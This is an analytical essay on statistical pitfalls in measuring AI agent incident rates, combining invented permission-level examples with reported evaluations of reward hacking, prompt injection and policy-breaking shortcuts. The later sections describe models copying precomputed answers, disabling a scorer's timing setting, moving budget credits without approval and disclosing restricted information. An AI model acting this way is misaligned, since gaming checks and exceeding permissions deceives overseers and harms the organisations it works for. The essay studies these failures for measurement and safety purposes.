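The encyclopedia cites simulations in which at most 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal, but cautions that this figure may not hold for real data. That caveat matters here because permission levels differ sharply in risk by design, and a single change to a default setting can move a large part of a company's work from one level to another.

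### Comparing the versions on the same episode mix

*Standardization* removes the effect of the mix by applying the same one to both versions. Let r = o·p be the incident rate within a stratum, and let W be the share of episodes that the stratum has in a chosen reference mix. The standardized incident rate is

S = Σ W·r

The analyst calculates S once with the old version's r and once with the new version's. Using the company's old mix as the reference, the rate is 42.9 per 100,000 for the old version and 38.6 for the new one. With the new mix, the rates are 123.3 and 110.9. The new version's rate is 10% lower with either mix. The same method works for pooled propensity if W is a share of opportunities instead of episodes. On the old distribution of opportunities, pooled propensity falls from 3.25% to 2.92%.

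The reference mix didn't affect the 10% because the training had the same proportional effect at every level. The mix would matter if training worked well in ordinary situations and badly in unusual ones. Suppose that training cuts propensity to a fifth of its old value in ask-first and auto-edit episodes (to 0.1% and 0.2%) but raises it from 4% to 4.2% under full access.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Change |
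|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized incident rate, old mix (per 100,000) | 42.9 | 42.6 | −1% |
| Standardized incident rate, new mix (per 100,000) | 123.3 | 126.7 | +3% |
| Average propensity, equal number of test scenes per level | 1.83% | 1.50% | −18% |
| Product of averages, old mix (per 100,000) | 10.6 | 4.4 | −59% |

Whether this version is safer depends on the reference mix. It is slightly safer for a company that rarely gives it full access, but slightly more dangerous for one that gives it full access in 15% of episodes. A single standardized figure would therefore be incomplete without its reference mix.

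The last two rows give the results of less careful methods for the same agent. A fixed test suite standardizes, since both versions face the same scenes, but the reference mix is whatever the testers happened to build. The product of averages falls by 59% while the true rate on the same mix barely changes. This error arises even with no change of mix, because the averaging gives 95% of the weight to levels where the training helped and there are few opportunities to do harm.

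In their work on the history of standardization, the statisticians Keiding and Clayton discuss a related choice between a ratio of averages and an average of ratios. In this example, the ratio of the new version's average incident rate to the old version's, on the old mix, is 0.99. The new-to-old ratios at the three levels are 0.2, 0.2 and 1.05, and their average over episodes is 0.24. A vendor could write that the new version had "reduced risk by 76% for the average episode", and the arithmetic would be right even though the number of deletions would be almost the same.

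### Splitting the change into mix and propensity

Standardization shows how the versions compare, but it doesn't account for the rise from 42.9 to 110.9. A decomposition that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 divides such a change into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates within strata. With 0 marking the period before the release and 1 the period after,

R₁ − R₀ = Σ (w₁ − w₀)·(r₀ + r₁)/2 + Σ (r₁ − r₀)·(w₀ + w₁)/2

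The first sum multiplies each stratum's change in share by its average incident rate over the two periods. The second multiplies each stratum's change in incident rate by its average share. For the safer version, where propensity fell by 10% in every stratum, the contributions per 100,000 episodes are as follows.

| Permission level | Change due to mix | Change due to propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-first | −0.1 | 0.0 |
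| Auto-edit | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Full access | +76.0 | −8.0 |
| Total | +76.4 | −8.3 |

The rise of 68.1 consists of 76.4 from the change in mix and −8.3 from the change in propensity. The second sum contains only a propensity effect here because the opportunity rate at each level did not change. In real data it would also include any change in those rates. For the version that looked safer but was worse, the same formula splits the fall of 23.4 into −26.4 from the mix and +3.0 from propensity.

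Using the average of the two periods in each sum avoids a choice that would otherwise affect the result. If the analyst holds the old period fixed, the formula has three parts:

R₁ − R₀ = Σ (w₁ − w₀)·r₀ + Σ (r₁ − r₀)·w₀ + Σ (w₁ − w₀)·(r₁ − r₀)

For the safer version these are +80.4, −4.3 and −8.0. The last part is the *interaction*, which exists only because the mix and the propensity both changed. Here it is negative because the extra full-access episodes ran on the safer version. Kitagawa's averaging splits the interaction equally between the other two parts, which changes +80.4 to +76.4 and −4.3 to −8.3.

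The U.S. Census Bureau's manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* lists the absence of an interaction term as an advantage because it makes the results easier to interpret. That is reasonable for a report with a single headline. But in this example the interaction is almost twice as large as the propensity effect on the old mix, and splitting it equally is only a convention. An analyst who wants to know how many deletions the training prevented after the release should use the new mix. Without the training, there would have been 123.3 deletions per 100,000 episodes instead of 110.9, so it prevented 12.3. On the old mix it would have prevented only 4.3, and the figure of 8.3 is the midpoint of the two.

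The manual also warns against confusing decomposition with regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each variable predicts an outcome. It notes that a person's race may be a significant predictor of poverty even though a change in racial composition contributes little to the change in poverty between two years. Likewise, permission level would predict deletions very strongly in any month's logs, but it would contribute nothing to the change in the deletion rate if the mix of permission levels had stayed the same.

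### When the new version itself changes the mix

The decomposition gives the same numbers whatever caused the mix to change, but the cause matters for deciding whether to hold the mix fixed at all. Simpson recognised that tables with identical numbers can need opposite treatment. In his first example, a baby playing with a pack of cards has dirtied some of them, preferring red cards to black and court cards (kings, queens and knaves) to plain ones. Among the dirty cards, 4 of the 12 red cards and 3 of the 8 black cards are court cards. Among the clean cards, the figures are 2 of 14 and 3 of 18. Red cards are therefore less likely than black ones to be court cards in both groups, but in the whole pack, as in any pack, 6 of the 26 cards of each colour are court cards.

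Simpson then relabeled these numbers to make the medical example. For the patients, he thought the separate tables were the sensible ones to use, because a treatment that helps men and helps women can hardly be worthless overall. For the cards, he thought the combined table was, because dirt has no bearing on how many red court cards a pack contains. He did not give a general rule for deciding which table to use.

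Pearl argues that the rule for when to stratify has to be causal, and that no amount of data on the variables can replace it. For example, a patient's sex affects both who takes a drug and who recovers, and the drug does not affect sex. Sex is therefore a *confounder*, and the analyst should compare patients of the same sex. Pearl's *back-door criterion* makes the rule exact. For a single variable, stratifying gives the true effect if the variable is not a result of the cause being studied and if it blocks every route by which some other cause could link that cause to the outcome. The resulting formula, as the encyclopedia writes it, has the same form as standardization, with the variable's distribution in the whole population as the reference mix.

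Some changes in the example company's mix would fit this description. A vendor might loosen the default permission setting in the same month it releases a new model, or the company might have hired senior engineers who prefer full access. Later episodes would then run on the new version and with more permissions, but for unrelated reasons. Permission level is a confounder in that case, so the standardized comparison is the right one for judging the release.

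But suppose that engineers give the agent full access more often *because* the new version seems safer. This is plausible, since most practitioners in the survey described earlier said that trust made them more likely to grant permission. Permission level is then a step on the causal path from the training to the deletions. The encyclopedia's example of such a step involves the contraceptive pill, which can cause blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevents pregnancy, which is itself a cause of clots. Comparing only women with the same pregnancy status would leave out the pill's effect on clots through preventing pregnancy. Holding permission levels fixed would similarly leave out the training's effect on deletions through users' trust.

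Under Pearl's version of the *sure-thing principle*, an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, "provided that the action does not change the distribution of the subpopulations". A drug therefore cannot be bad for men and bad for women but good for people overall, since taking it does not change anyone's sex. But a safety measure can lower risk at every permission level and still raise it overall, because people can respond to it by changing permission levels.

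Early COVID-19 data showed a higher overall case fatality rate in Italy than in China, but the rate was higher in China in every age group. In *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, the right comparison depends on whether the analyst wants a direct, indirect or total effect. The same distinction applies to the example company. If the release caused the whole change in mix, its total effect is an increase of 68.1 deletions per 100,000 episodes. The direct effect, with permissions unchanged, is a reduction, but the indirect effect through permissions is a much larger increase. In that case, the Kitagawa terms have a causal meaning that they lack when the mix changed for other reasons.

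#### When both explanations are partly true

In practice a release would probably coincide with some unrelated changes and cause others. Suppose that a looser default would have moved the company's mix to 65% ask-first, 27% auto-edit and 8% full access even without the release, and that trust in the new version then moved it to 55/30/15. If the company had kept the old version, it would have had 67.0 deletions per 100,000 episodes, so the release raised the rate by 43.9. The pooled comparison overstates this increase as 68.1, and the standardized comparison shows a decrease.

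The company could not recover the 43.9 from its logs alone unless it could separate the two reasons for the change. It could find the figure by experiment, giving the new version to a random half of its teams and leaving the old version with the rest. The default would affect both halves equally, so comparing their incident rates would give 110.9 against 67.0. The teams must choose their own permission levels, since fixing the levels would measure only the direct effect. The experiment also requires that teams with the old version don't relax because they have heard good things about the new one.

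Pearl notes that in some causal structures neither the pooled nor the stratified data give the correct answer. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, object that no example of the paradox in the literature is of this kind, and wonder whether the possibility is only a mathematical artifice. The case of a partly caused change of mix suggests that it is more than that, since it requires only that two things happen in the same month.

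#### Episodes that change strata

Stratified rates can also mislead when different people or episodes make up each stratum after the release. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) discusses the joke, perhaps wrongly attributed to Will Rogers, that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Doctors call this effect stage migration. Better diagnosis moves mildly ill people from the healthy group to the ill group, which raises life expectancy in both groups even though nobody receives better treatment.

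An unchanged agent could also look safer at every permission level if engineers change which level they use. Suppose that 1,000 opportunities to delete data arise in ask-first episodes. The agent deletes data in 0.4% of the 900 routine ones and 2% of the 100 harder ones, for an average of 0.56%. Another 1,000 opportunities arise under full access, where the propensity is 4%. After a new release, the engineers with the harder tasks tire of approving commands and switch to full access, but the agent still deletes data in 2% of those opportunities. Propensity falls from 0.56% to 0.4% in ask-first episodes and from 4% to 3.8% under full access, while the expected number of deletions stays at 45.6.

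When this happens gradually, it can produce a trend. Alipourfard and colleagues retell an example by Vaupel and Yashin about released prisoners, whose rate of return to prison declines over time. People may become more law-abiding with age, but the rate would also decline if some never reoffended and others always did, because the reoffenders would leave the population as they were caught. Similarly, a company that withdraws full access from any team whose agent deletes data will see the deletion rate among the remaining full-access teams fall month by month. The fall is welcome, but it would be wrong to attribute it to the model.

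For both reasons, a fall in propensity within each stratum of the logs is weaker evidence of a safer model than it might seem from the first table. Running both versions on the same tasks, or assigning versions to tasks at random, would show whether the model had changed. Finer strata would help only if they separated the harder tasks from the routine ones.

Another hidden variable can always undo the result of a stratified comparison. In *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials*, Fenton, Neil and Constantinou (2015) describe a hypothetical trial of 800 people in which a drug does better overall (63% recover with it and 52% without it) and in each sex. When they split the same people by age as well, the drug does worse in all four groups. They conclude that even randomized trials are vulnerable to this kind of reversal, and they dispute Pearl's claim that the paradox is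 resolved.

Their arithmetic is correct, but the example needs 320 of the 400 people under 40 to receive the drug. Random assignment would give about 200, with a standard deviation of about 7, so such an imbalance would essentially never occur by chance. The objection is much stronger against comparisons before and after a release, which involve no random assignment. A team that chooses its own permission level may differ from other teams in many ways that the logs don't record.

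### Which comparison fits which question

In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, Hand (1994) complained that too much statistical work adopts familiar techniques without considering in depth whether the questions they answer are the right ones. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay similarly argue that, in a Simpson's reversal, the pooled and separate tables can both give meaningful answers for the same data in the same context, depending on what the analyst wants to know. The company's case is a good example, since the safety training made the agent better but the company's data less safe.

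A developer deciding whether the new training method works should use the standardized comparison, because it shows whether the model is safer under the same conditions. The method reduces deletions at every permission level, so the developer should keep it. Going back to the old version with permissions still at 55/30/15 would raise the rate from 110.9 to 123.3.

The company's customers want to know whether their data are at greater risk than before, so the pooled rates are the right ones for them, even though the agent would have been safer had everyone kept the old settings. The pooled rates are also right for an insurer that has to price next month's losses. Blyth, the mathematician who gave the paradox its name in 1972, used a guessing game to show that a purely predictive choice can reasonably rely on pooled figures. In a version for this example, a player draws one episode from either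 the old version's log or the new version's and wins a dollar if it contains a deletion. A player who will be told the episode's permission level before choosing should prefer the old log at every level, but a player who won't be told should prefer the new log. The player is only predicting what a log contains, so choosing the old one doesn't reduce anyone's risk.

A regulator or a safety team may need to know the total effect of a release, including how users respond. If a developer knows that users grant more access to versions that seem safer, the extra access is a foreseeable result of releasing them. The developer might then release the new version with tighter defaults for production credentials. With the safer version and the old mix, the company would have 38.6 deletions per 100,000 episodes, a lower rate than it ever had.

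Even a pooled rate leaves out growth in use. If the company runs 150,000 episodes a month after the release instead of 100,000, the rate of 110.9 per 100,000 means about 166 deletions a month, up from 43 before. If the mix had not changed, deletions would still have risen to about 58 a month, despite the 10% improvement.

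## What controlled agent tests show about task types

In the invented company, the agent was eight times as likely to delete data under full access as in ask-first episodes. Researchers who run one model on many staged tasks have measured larger gaps. The widest is in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a suite of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it cheated more than 43 times as often, or in at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task it cheated every time.

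METR calls this cheating *reward hacking*: getting a high score by exploiting the scoring code or the task setup instead of doing the work. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the scoring software for the correct answer, returned it, and switched off the setting that let the scorer measure the real running time. Gaming a test doesn't destroy anyone's data, but the cheating rate splits into opportunity and propensity just as the deletion rate does.

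### How far rates differ between tasks

Cheating also seems to cluster by task in newer models. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It published no percentage or breakdown by task, but the clustering shows up in its estimates of the model's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR instead discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every run of those tasks.

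Differences between broad types of work can be much smaller. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) ran 13 models on four families of multi-step tasks. o3 cheated in 7.5% of cases on data pipelines, 10.2% on rebuilding records from several files, 13.2% on searching server logs and 14.5% on speeding up programs. Each model got 10 instances of six steps per family, or about 60 scored steps. At that sample size, o3's lowest rate corresponds to four or five cases and its highest to about nine, a gap that chance could easily produce. Some of the published family rates are as low as 0.3%, which 60 steps can't yield directly, so the figures must involve further averaging. Data pipelines had the lowest rate for all 11 models that cheated at all, which is better evidence of a difference between families than any single gap.

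*Instrumental Choices* falls between these two cases. Its seven tasks are operations jobs that the agent does in a terminal. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, which company policy forbids in most versions of the task. In one task, the agent must cover a budget shortfall before the cloud provider slows the company's services, and the shortcut is to move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Ten models each attempted every task three times in each of eight versions, and they took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%).

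Three tasks account for 73 of the 86 cases: the budget task, a software rollout that runs into a maintenance window, and an analysis job on a machine that is about to shut down. Each task had 240 runs, so the rate is 10.1% on these three and 1.4% on the other four (13 cases in 960 runs). On average, dropping one of the three would lower the overall rate to 4.3%, and dropping one of the other four would raise it to 5.7%.

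The usual 95% confidence interval for 86 cases in 1,680 runs is about 4.2% to 6.3%. It reflects the variation expected from rerunning the same seven tasks but leaves out the uncertainty about which tasks to include. The researchers estimated this second uncertainty for a different quantity, the 14.8-percentage-point gap in rates between two Gemini models, which produced 57 of the 86 cases, and the other eight models. Treating every run as independent gives an interval of about 10.7 to 18.9 points for the gap, but resampling whole tasks widens it to 5.2 to 26.6. The gap stayed positive whichever task they removed, so the choice of tasks affects its size far more than its direction.

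### Differences in opportunity and differences in propensity

A gap in cheating rates between two sets of tasks can come from opportunity, propensity or both. METR suggests several reasons why o3 cheated more on RE-Bench than on HCAST. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to consider cheating. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, or the difference in agent software may have mattered.

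A visible scoring function could affect opportunity or propensity, and METR's figures can't be used to separate the two because METR did not count the runs that offered a way to cheat. If every RE-Bench run offered one but only 2.3% of HCAST runs did, a constant propensity of 30% would produce both of METR's rates, and the product of averages would be exactly right despite the 43-fold gap in incidents. If every run in both suites offered a way to cheat, the whole gap would be in propensity. The product would still be right for the tests, because the opportunity rate would be the same in both suites, but it would be badly wrong for a company where work like RE-Bench offered far more opportunities than work like HCAST.

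Detection differed between the suites too. On RE-Bench, METR inspected unusually high scores by hand, and then every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. On HCAST it had another model flag suspicious runs and checked those. When METR compared the two methods on runs of an older Claude model, both found the same two cases, the monitoring model found two more, and the score check found one more. If the methods miss cases independently of each other, that suggests about six cases in all, of which the monitoring model caught four. Missing a third of cases would put o3's true HCAST rate near 1%, and the gap would still be almost thirtyfold. (Cases that are hard for one method are probably hard for the other, so the monitor may have missed more than a third. It would have to miss nearly all of them to explain the gap.)

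Thaman's benchmark separates the two factors better, because each step comes in a standard and a hard version. The hard version has the same shortcuts but takes more work to complete honestly, with larger data, decoys and tighter time limits. The median successful honest run took 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions. o3's cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, although a rise as small as the second could be chance. Because the opportunities were the same, the increase has to come from propensity.

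Thaman also removed opportunities to cheat. In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte server log, which takes about eight tool calls. o3 listed the files in its workspace, found one that held the precomputed answers for the scoring software, and copied them in two calls. When Thaman blocked access to the folder containing that file, o3 did the work honestly. Across all models and tasks, a set of such changes cut the cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%).

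In *Instrumental Choices*, whether the official procedure worked had the biggest influence on how often the models took the shortcut. They took it in 4 of 210 runs when the procedure was open and in 37 of 210 when the researchers had blocked it. The shortcut was available in both versions, so the opportunity rate, as defined here, was 100% each time, and only the propensity changed, from 1.9% to 17.6%. In 74 of the 83 cases that a later review confirmed, the agent had tried the official route first. The researchers caution that the effect is specific to the way their tasks block the procedure.

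Both results suggest a way for the covariance to be positive in real work. If companies give agents broad access mainly for long, difficult jobs, the episodes with the most opportunities are also the ones where honest work is hard and procedures often fail. One example would be a database migration that stalls halfway with the production credentials already loaded. The tests support the propensity half of this argument, but they don't cover how companies grant access.

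Mitigations don't lower propensity equally across tasks either. When the researchers reran the three high-rate tasks on the two Gemini models with the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles rather than break policy cut that to 4 of 18, as did each of two other measures. Of the 12 shortcuts that remained across the three measures, nine were in the budget task and none in the analysis job. A company that measured such a reminder's effect on a mixed suite would average large effects on some tasks with small effects on others, and most of its opportunities might be in tasks where the effect is small. METR added four different instructions to one RE-Bench task, including one not to cheat, and o3 still planned to cheat in a majority of runs.

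### When propensity doesn't respond to the possible damage

If agents were most careful where they could do the most harm, the covariance would tend to be negative and the product of averages would overstate the risk. Agents showed little such care in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, acting on 65.5% of requests that concerned a contained, low-impact system and 64.0% of those that concerned a shared or production system. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks, varying how clearly it stated the action, how clearly it identified the target, and how far a mistake would spread. They left the environment unchanged, so the difference comes only from the wording.

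Propensity is nearly constant here, so the covariance is close to zero. However the opportunities are distributed, the opportunity-weighted propensity must be between 64.0% and 65.5%. If the analyst uses the midpoint, 64.75%, as the average propensity, the bias factor is between 0.99 and 1.01. Even if 99% of the opportunities arose on production systems, stratifying by possible damage would change the estimate by about 1%.

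With this flat propensity, the company's agent would be as likely to act on an unclear instruction on a live database as on a test copy, so the expected harm would rise in proportion to the damage an incident could do. *Instrumental Choices* also found that describing the stakes as critical left the rate of shortcuts unchanged, and that adding a threat to the company's existence changed it by half a percentage point.

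The pooled rates of 65.5% and 64.0% weight every run equally. The researchers note that this tilts them towards OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4, one of the five combinations of agent software and model, which acted in about 83% of its runs. The rates are consistent with this combination supplying about 44% of the runs, if the other four supplied equal numbers. Weighting the five combinations equally gives 58.0% and 55.9%, and the main result holds because the bias factor still lies between 0.98 and 1.02. Four of the five combinations acted slightly less often when the damage could spread, by between 0.1 and 5 points, and the fifth acted 1.4 points more often.

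Other variables in the same study had much larger effects. Among the runs in which an agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target, but in 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Staff who know the systems well presumably name their targets more precisely, so propensity could differ between groups of users even when they do the same work.

The *over-scope rate*, the share of runs in which the agent's action went further than the task required, also varied with the part of the system being changed. It ranged from 14.4% for managing issues and project boards to 77.2% for infrastructure settings, with software releases at 16.0% and deployment and traffic control at 59.8%. The researchers explain that a mistake in a release usually affects one object, while a change to traffic routing or capacity affects everything that depends on it. They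 add that the infrastructure figure is based on few tasks and indicates a trend more than a precise rate.

These differences would bias an estimate if access were correlated with them. Suppose that half of a company's episodes are release work and half are deployment work, and that the agent can reach live customer traffic in 5% of the release episodes and 50% of the deployment episodes (both access rates are invented). Using the study's over-scope rates as propensities, the average opportunity rate is 27.5%, the average propensity is 37.9%, and their product is 10.4%. The true rate in this example is 15.4%, almost 50% higher. An analyst who stratified the episodes by possible damage would have missed this error.

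### A test that recorded both factors

All of these tests measure how often a model does something wrong, but rarely how often it had the chance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) report both for the same runs in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They mainly argue that nobody can tell why an agent failed just by reading its transcript. As a cautionary example, they reanalysed ActBench, a public collection of agent-safety tests that pairs ordinary tasks with attacked versions, in which someone has planted harmful content where the agent will come across it.

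The researchers sorted 15,960 attack runs by where the planted content was. In some runs it was in a *service response*, the data an outside service returns to the agent. In others it was in a *local file*, a category that also covers the agent's stored memory and tool descriptions. They then searched each transcript for the first appearance of the planted content, which they call the exposure, and checked whether the run ended in an unsafe action. Exposure corresponds to an opportunity, and the share of exposed runs that end unsafely corresponds to propensity.

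| Where the attack was | Runs | Exposure located | Unsafe after a located exposure | Unsafe with no located exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service response | 13,500 | 13,048 (96.65%) | 7,629 (58.47%) | 181 |
| Local file | 2,460 | 1,705 (69.31%) | 1,122 (65.81%) | 267 |
| All runs | 15,960 | 14,753 (92.44%) | 8,751 (59.32%) | 448 |

Exposure was more common in service responses, but unsafe action was more common after exposure through local files, so the covariance between exposure rate and propensity is negative. With every run counting equally, the average propensity is 59.6%. Multiplying it by the average exposure rate of 92.44% gives 55.1%, which is about a quarter of a percentage point higher than the actual rate of runs with both an exposure and an unsafe action, 54.8%.

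This is the only direct measurement of the bias among these tests, and it is tiny, but the test's design guaranteed a small bias. By the Fréchet bounds, the bias factor can't exceed one divided by the opportunity rate. With an opportunity rate of 92.44%, that upper limit is 1.08, and the lower bound is 0.94. In the example company, where 1.32% of episodes contained an opportunity, the upper limit is 76. A test that puts an opportunity in nearly every run can't reveal a large heterogeneity bias, even if the bias in deployment is large.

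#### Missing exposures

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no exposure in 1,207 runs. The agent may never have come across the planted content in those runs, and so had no opportunity, or it may have read the content in a form their search missed, leaving a gap in the log. The 448 unsafe runs among them suggest gaps, because an agent that never saw the attack would have little reason to carry it out.

They also suggest that not all of the missing exposures are gaps. If they all were, and missed exposures led to unsafe actions as often as located ones, about 59% of the 1,207 runs would have ended unsafely, but only 37% did. If we also assume that no agent acted unsafely without an exposure, about 715 of the runs were gaps and the rest had no opportunity. Neither assumption is certain, since an agent can also act unsafely for reasons unrelated to the attack.

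| Reading of the 1,207 runs | Opportunity rate, service / local | Propensity, service / local | Product of averages | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None had an opportunity | 96.7% / 69.3% | 58.5% / 65.8% | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| About 715 were logging gaps | 98.9% / 85.8% | 58.5% / 65.8% | 57.8% | 57.6% |
| All were logging gaps | 100% / 100% | 57.9% / 56.5% | 57.6% | 57.6% |

The bias is at most about a quarter of a percentage point under any assumption about the missing runs. Those assumptions move the true rate by 2.8 points, more than ten times the bias. They can also reverse the comparison of propensities. Attacks in local files look more effective than attacks in service responses if none of the missing runs had an opportunity, but slightly less effective if all of them did.

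Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not conclude which route is more dangerous. Before looking at the outcomes, they had required the search to locate at least 70% of exposures in each category, because with a lower share the comparison would depend on what the search could find. Local files missed the threshold by 17 runs, so the researchers declared the comparison impossible to evaluate. They also point out that the search could match service responses more easily. It accepted any part of the altered data field, including text the attacker had left unchanged, but for local files it looked only for the changed passages. Some of the 96.65% may therefore be false matches, and the real difference in exposure may be smaller than 27 points.

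The same problem would arise in a company's logs, and would probably be worse. If the log fails to record an opportunity, the opportunity rate comes out too low. If the log still records the deletion that followed, dividing all deletions by the recorded opportunities gives a propensity that is too high. These errors cancel when the analyst multiplies the two figures from the same log, but not when the propensity comes from a test suite.

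### Averages over scenarios that researchers chose

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks fixed and varied the working conditions, which the tests described so far held roughly constant. The researchers ran six models on 210 workplace tasks, each containing a hazard such as restricted information or a risky operation. For every task, they varied three influences on the agent: how its supervisor treated it, what other agents encouraged it to do, and what its long-term memory contained. Each influence could be protective, neutral or adverse, and they tested 16 of the 27 combinations.

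With all three influences neutral, GPT-5.2 behaved unsafely in 30.0% of runs. The rate fell to 13.9% when its memory contained notes that reinforced caution. It rose to 74.8% with an adverse supervisor and to 79.0% with one combination of two adverse influences. The tasks were the same each time, so a stratum defined by task type alone would contain episodes whose propensities differ almost sixfold. Tencent's HY-3 behaved unsafely far less often in every condition, but its rate also varied severalfold, from 6.2% with a supportive supervisor to 28.6% with the combination that produced GPT-5.2's 79.0% rate.

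The effects of the three influences aren't additive, either. Averaged over the six models, the agent disclosed information without authorization in 16.5% of runs with no adverse influence, 60.1% with two, and 50.3% with all three. An analyst could not have predicted that drop by measuring each influence separately, so finding the propensity for hurried users with a careless team and bad stored notes requires testing that combination.

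Two features of the design limit how well these figures apply to the deletion example. The adverse supervisor explicitly asked the agent to act before approval, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations, so the 74.8% partly measures obedience to a bad instruction. Every task also contained a hazard, so the rates don't show how common opportunities are.

The averages in these studies also depend on the mix of scenarios the researchers chose. *Instrumental Choices* gives each of its eight versions 210 runs, so the version with the blocked procedure makes up an eighth of the runs but supplies 37 of the 86 cases. Another 18 cases come from two versions in which the policy *permitted* the shortcut, so they broke no rule. A company that otherwise resembles the baseline version would see a rate of 2.7% if the official procedure failed in 5% of episodes, and 9.8% if it failed in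 half. The published average of 5.1% would be right for a company whose procedure fails at a particular rate between 5% and 50%, and the benchmark doesn't show which companies those are.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp show the same thing with ActBench. Service responses carried the attack in 84.9% of the runs that ended unsafely, but they also carried it in 84.6% of the tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and the type of unsafe behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The 84.9% therefore mostly reflects how many tasks of each kind the benchmark's designers wrote, rather than a greater danger from service responses.

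The published rates limit how large this bias could be. If a test's rates carried over to a real deployment, dividing the lowest and highest rates by the test's average would give the range of possible bias factors, as it did for the two levels of possible damage.

| Test | Groups compared | Lowest and highest rate | Average | Possible bias factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coding Agents Are Guessing* | Two levels of possible damage | 64.0%, 65.5% | 64.75% | 0.99 to 1.01 |
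| Pakhomov and Nijkamp | Two routes of attack | 58.5%, 65.8% | 59.6% | 0.98 to 1.10 |
| Thaman, o3 only | Four task families | 7.5%, 14.5% | 11.4% | 0.66 to 1.28 |
| *Instrumental Choices* | Three high-rate tasks, four others | 1.4%, 10.1% | 5.1% | 0.26 to 1.98 |
| METR, o3 only | HCAST, RE-Bench | 0.7%, 30% | 15.4% | 0.05 to 1.95 |

Each average reflects the test's own mix of runs, except in the first, third and last rows, which weight the groups equally. The last two rows probably overstate the spread in propensity, because the three high-rate tasks were grouped only after they turned out to have high rates, and some of METR's gap may come from differences in opportunities. But finer groups would widen every range, and so would a suite made up mostly of safe tasks. If 95% of METR's runs had been on HCAST, for example, the average would have been 2.2%. For a company whose opportunities all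 arose in work like RE-Bench, the true rate would then be about 14 times the product of the averages.

It is a strong assumption that the measured rates carry over to deployment. *Instrumental Choices* warns that its results could mislead if treated as estimates of deployment risk, since the tasks are short, involve no live users and have no irreversible consequences. Models can also notice that they are in a test. A search of the 1,680 transcripts found 11 clear signs of this, but it could not detect awareness that a model didn't express. METR also observed a good deal of reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. If awareness makes models behave better, the measured propensities are too low, perhaps by different amounts in different tasks.

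The right weights for these rates depend on how often each kind of task occurs in real use and how often it contains an opportunity. Only records of deployed agents can show these frequencies.

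## What records of deployed agents show about users and permissions

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of two sets of usage records. Records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, cover whole sessions, so the researchers could follow a user's work from start to finish, but nearly all of that work is software engineering. Records from the public programming interface (API), through which thousands of customers run agents of their own design, cover more varied work, but they consist of the 998,481 separate tool calls described earlier, which Anthropic can't link into sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the transcripts, so Claude read them and estimated how risky each call was, how independently the agent was acting and whether a person was involved.

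Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude again classified the sessions, this time by type of work and by how well the user seemed to know the subject.

### Users, tasks and permissions change together

The table lists the differences that matter most for opportunity. A turn is the agent's work between two consecutive user messages.

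| What differs | Measure | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience with Claude Code | Sessions in which the user auto-approves every action | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Experience with Claude Code | Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Complexity of the task | API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (most complex tasks) |
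| Knowledge of the subject | Agent actions per prompt | About 5 (novices) | About 12 (experts) |

Full auto-approval corresponds to full access in the example company, and experienced users choose it about twice as often as less experienced users. Manual approval was the default during the study, so some of the difference may come from people changing a setting they had never wanted.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a shift from checking each step in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. It also suggests that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more input. But even close monitoring is poor protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds, like the one at PocketOS. Interruptions can stop an agent that would otherwise spend ten minutes editing the wrong files, so they should lower the propensity for slow kinds of damage much more than for sudden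 ones.

On the API, people supervise agents less on harder tasks. Nobody is involved in 13% of calls on the simplest tasks and 33% on the most complex. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably higher. In Thaman's tests, described earlier, models cheated more on harder versions of the same step. If both patterns hold in the same deployments, agents get the least supervision in the episodes where they are most inclined to cheat. Claude Code might offset this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments.

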